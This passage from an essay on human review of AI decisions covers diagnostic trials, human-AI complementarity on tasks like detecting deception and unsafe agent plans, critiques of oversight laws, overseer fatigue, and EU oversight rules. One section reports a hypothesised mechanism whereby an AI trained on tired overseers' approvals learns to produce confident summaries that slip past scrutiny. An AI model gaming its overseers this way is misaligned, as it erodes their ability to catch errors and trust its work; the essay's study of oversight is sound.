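Medicine provides a more direct test of whether professionals add anything to a strong AI. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, in which average diagnostic accuracy was 75% with traditional resources and 82% to 85% with an AI system designed to compare its opinion with theirs. The AI alone scored 90%. Its lead over the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant, but there was no evidence that they improved on its accuracy.

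### Why a less accurate reviewer can still help

A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine overall can still be right when the machine is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often this happens. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on tasks such as checking facts, detecting deception and spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The table compares these answers with those of Sonnet, an Anthropic model.

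| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The people were right on 62.5% of items and the AI on 65.3%. If someone could always tell which to believe, accuracy would rise to 78%. The people also complemented the AI better than a second AI model did, because the two models more often made the same mistakes.

It is hard to tell whether to trust the AI or the people on a given item. By the break-even rule, replacing the AI's answer with the people's would help only where the AI had more than about a 39% chance of being wrong, which is above its average error rate of 35%. This assumes that people are equally good at catching its errors on all items. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and answer sources. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points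 below that of the better source alone.

AI help made people's answers less useful as a check on the AI. Without help, people were right on 37% of the items the AI got wrong. When the AI offered them three possible answers with reasons, that fell to 21%. A method that split each item into smaller questions had a similar effect. People with help did better on the items the AI got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, and measuring only that would have hidden the loss.

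Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which AI models did badly, so these figures probably overstate how often people can correct a strong model. The online workers may also be less skilled than a bank's analysts.

The same reasoning applies when the gap is much wider. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 hard cases and a physician working alone is right in 40. Given only those totals, the physician could be right in anywhere from none to all of the 20 cases the AI gets wrong. If their errors were independent, the physician would be right in about eight of those 20 cases and wrong in about 48 of the 80 the AI gets right. A physician who always insisted on their own answer would then introduce about six errors for every one they corrected.

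A physician reviewing an AI's diagnosis doesn't have to insist on their own, and may notice that a test result rules out a rare disease they would never have thought of. To know whether such a reviewer is useful, a hospital needs to measure how many of the AI's errors they catch and how many of its correct answers they overturn, because their score when working alone doesn't measure either.

The third premise is therefore true of some reviewers and some cases. About a tenth of the bail judges improved on their algorithm, but nobody could identify them. As AI improves, fewer reviewers will be better than the machine overall, and an organisation will have to rely more on people who have information that the machine lacks. It is still unknown whether these people can use that information well under a heavy workload, because neither of Vaccaro and colleagues' analyses compares light workloads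 with heavy ones.

### Is human review a false safeguard?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human review can do harm even when an individual reviewer sometimes catches a mistake. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. The argument runs:

1. Governments justify using risky algorithms by promising that a person will catch the mistakes.
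2. People can't reliably catch them.
3. Oversight rules therefore make flawed algorithms look safe, and shift the blame from those who chose them to those who operate them.

Green gives the example of a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld a man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can't improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences, so the court was approving the tool on condition that it had no effect.

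In another example, a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man. The police chief blamed the investigation, not the technology, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have been more careful, but they had not chosen to use such an unreliable system.

Green would make agencies publish evidence that an algorithm suits the decision and that any planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the evidence before the agency could use the algorithm. But if a decision needs little discretion, Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make it mostly or entirely alone, and warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. This is close to AWS's position on routine cases.

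The second premise is too broad. The Allegheny staff corrected many wrong scores, as Green acknowledges, and people improved on the AI at identifying birds. A safer premise is that nobody should assume review works until someone has tested it. The conclusion also needs evidence about what governments would do if they couldn't use human oversight as a justification. Green shows that courts and agencies use it this way, but without that option some might automate the decision and offer people less protection.

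Part of the argument against relying on human supervision would hold even if reviewers made no mistakes. Green points out that accurate oversight can't fix a system whose purpose is unjust, such as one that expands surveillance, and may make that system harder to oppose.

Overload strengthens the practical part of the argument. If the bank's alerts double and it hires nobody, each alert gets three and a half minutes instead of seven. The bank can still truthfully tell customers and regulators that an analyst reviews every refusal.

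### What people are owed

Some defenders of human review would keep it even if it made decisions no more accurate. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list correcting errors as only one of the roles a person can have. Others are to justify a decision, to respect the dignity of the person affected and to be accountable for the result. The argument is roughly:

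1. Anyone who suffers a serious decision is owed reasons, a chance to contest it and someone who answers for it.
2. Only a person can provide these.
3. Organisations therefore owe a person to those affected, however accurate the machine is.

The most serious objection to giving everyone a human decision is that it may lead to wrong decisions for other people. If software is right 90% of the time and a person 75%, human decisions would produce 15 more errors in every 100 cases. The people who suffer those errors also have a claim to fair treatment.

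The premises also don't require a person to make or approve each decision. A bank could let software refuse an application, name a manager responsible for the software, and let the applicant appeal to someone who can reverse the refusal. According to The Next Web, Amazon similarly gives each AI agent its own identity in the activity log and holds the person who deployed it responsible for any damage. IBM has warned that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", because a reviewer with little control takes the blame.

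Green notes that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and that a remedy can come too late. But a human reviewer is more likely to improve accuracy at this stage, because the applicant can supply facts that the model didn't have, such as why an address doesn't match.

Overload can also deny people the hearing that this argument is meant to secure, even when the decision is right. A reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on a refusal has not considered the person's circumstances. The argument therefore supports a minimum amount of time per case, which an argument from accuracy alone might not. Appeals would need staff as well. If all 128 applicants whom the bank's neutral analyst rejects in a month appealed, and each appeal took half an hour, the appeals would take 64 hours, almost as much time as the bank now spends reviewing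 alerts.

### Overseers set up to fail

If reviewers miss errors because of how their work is organised, a poor record may be a reason to change the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make this case for people who supervise AI agents, and summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their reasoning is:

1. Overseeing an agent takes attention, an understanding of what it is doing and skill in the underlying work.
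2. Prolonged use of automation wears these down, and today's agents are not designed to protect them.
3. Developers and employers could protect them through better tools and working conditions.
4. They should therefore treat the needs of overseers as being as important as the agent's abilities.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails.

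Mitchell and colleagues describe another danger, specific to AI that learns from human feedback. A tired overseer may approve a plan because its summary is short and confident. If developers then train on that approval as a sign of good work, the next version may produce more summaries of that kind, which are even easier to approve without thought. The mechanism is plausible, but they report no measurements of it in a deployed agent.

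Some of their proposals deal directly with workload. Employers could enforce breaks, divide long tasks into shifts, and rotate people between work with and without AI. They could also drop output targets and make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving. Another proposal is to plant known errors and give reviewers a break or retraining when they miss one. That rule would need care, because even a reviewer who catches 85% of errors will miss about one planted error in seven.

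Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as it works. They agree that better explanations and records would help, but do not think these could cure fatigue. They also doubt that training AI to match human preferences will make oversight unnecessary, since people often prefer confident and agreeable answers that discourage checking.

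A harder objection is that good design may not be enough. Asking doctors to make their own judgement first didn't help them catch the errors of a failing machine, and both kinds of help that Shi and colleagues tested made people worse at correcting the AI. Even a rested reviewer with excellent tools adds no accuracy if the machine already makes better use of everything the reviewer knows. Many of the proposed safeguards also take time, so an organisation that adopts them will need more reviewers or fewer cases.

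The evidence also doesn't fully support the claim that oversight itself erodes ability. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it didn't measure whether they could check an agent's work. The colonoscopy studies have found conflicting results on whether doctors lose skill after using AI.

Employers decide how many cases each reviewer gets. If reviewers catch errors at 40 cases a day but miss them at 100, their failure at 100 is evidence of understaffing, not evidence that human review is useless. Overload weakens the case for supervision itself only if nobody is willing to pay for enough reviewers to keep the workload at a level where review works.

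### What the law asks of overseers

European law requires human oversight of many AI systems but leaves most of these questions to the organisations involved. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

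Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Most companies now have until December 2027, according to *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026). The European Commission proposed a later deadline of August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

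Neither article would necessarily protect the bank's applicants. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts AI that detects financial fraud, so neither is likely to apply to the bank's model.

Data-protection law is more likely to apply. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. If an organisation relies on the contract or consent exemption, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

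Green mainly criticises this rule for the word "solely", which gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer. Regulators have tried to prevent this by requiring reviewers to weigh all the relevant information. The EU's Court of Justice also narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A bank whose analysts routinely approve whatever the model recommends may therefore still be making automated decisions under the law.

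Reviewers may agree with software very often because the software is right. Frequent agreement is therefore a poor test of whether a decision is really automated, although some guidance treats it as a sign of this. Claude Code's approval rate doesn't prove carelessness for the same reason.

None of these articles limits how many cases a person may review or sets a minimum time for each. The "necessary support" in Article 26 could be read to include enough time, but the Act doesn't specify how much. The EU's general working-time rules limit hours and require rest, but an employer could still double the number of cases per hour. Article 14 comes closest to a staffing rule. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

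The law doesn't require organisations to prove that their reviewers catch errors. Developers of high-risk systems must document what oversight measures are needed, but they can do so without testing reviewers on cases where the machine is wrong. McClune complains that nobody explains how to carry out or enforce the oversight requirement. McClune also mentions a report that several contractors hired to grade OpenAI's answers lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

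A law can address both overload and uneven expertise. The American rules for cytology, for example, cap the daily workload and make laboratories check each screener's accuracy.
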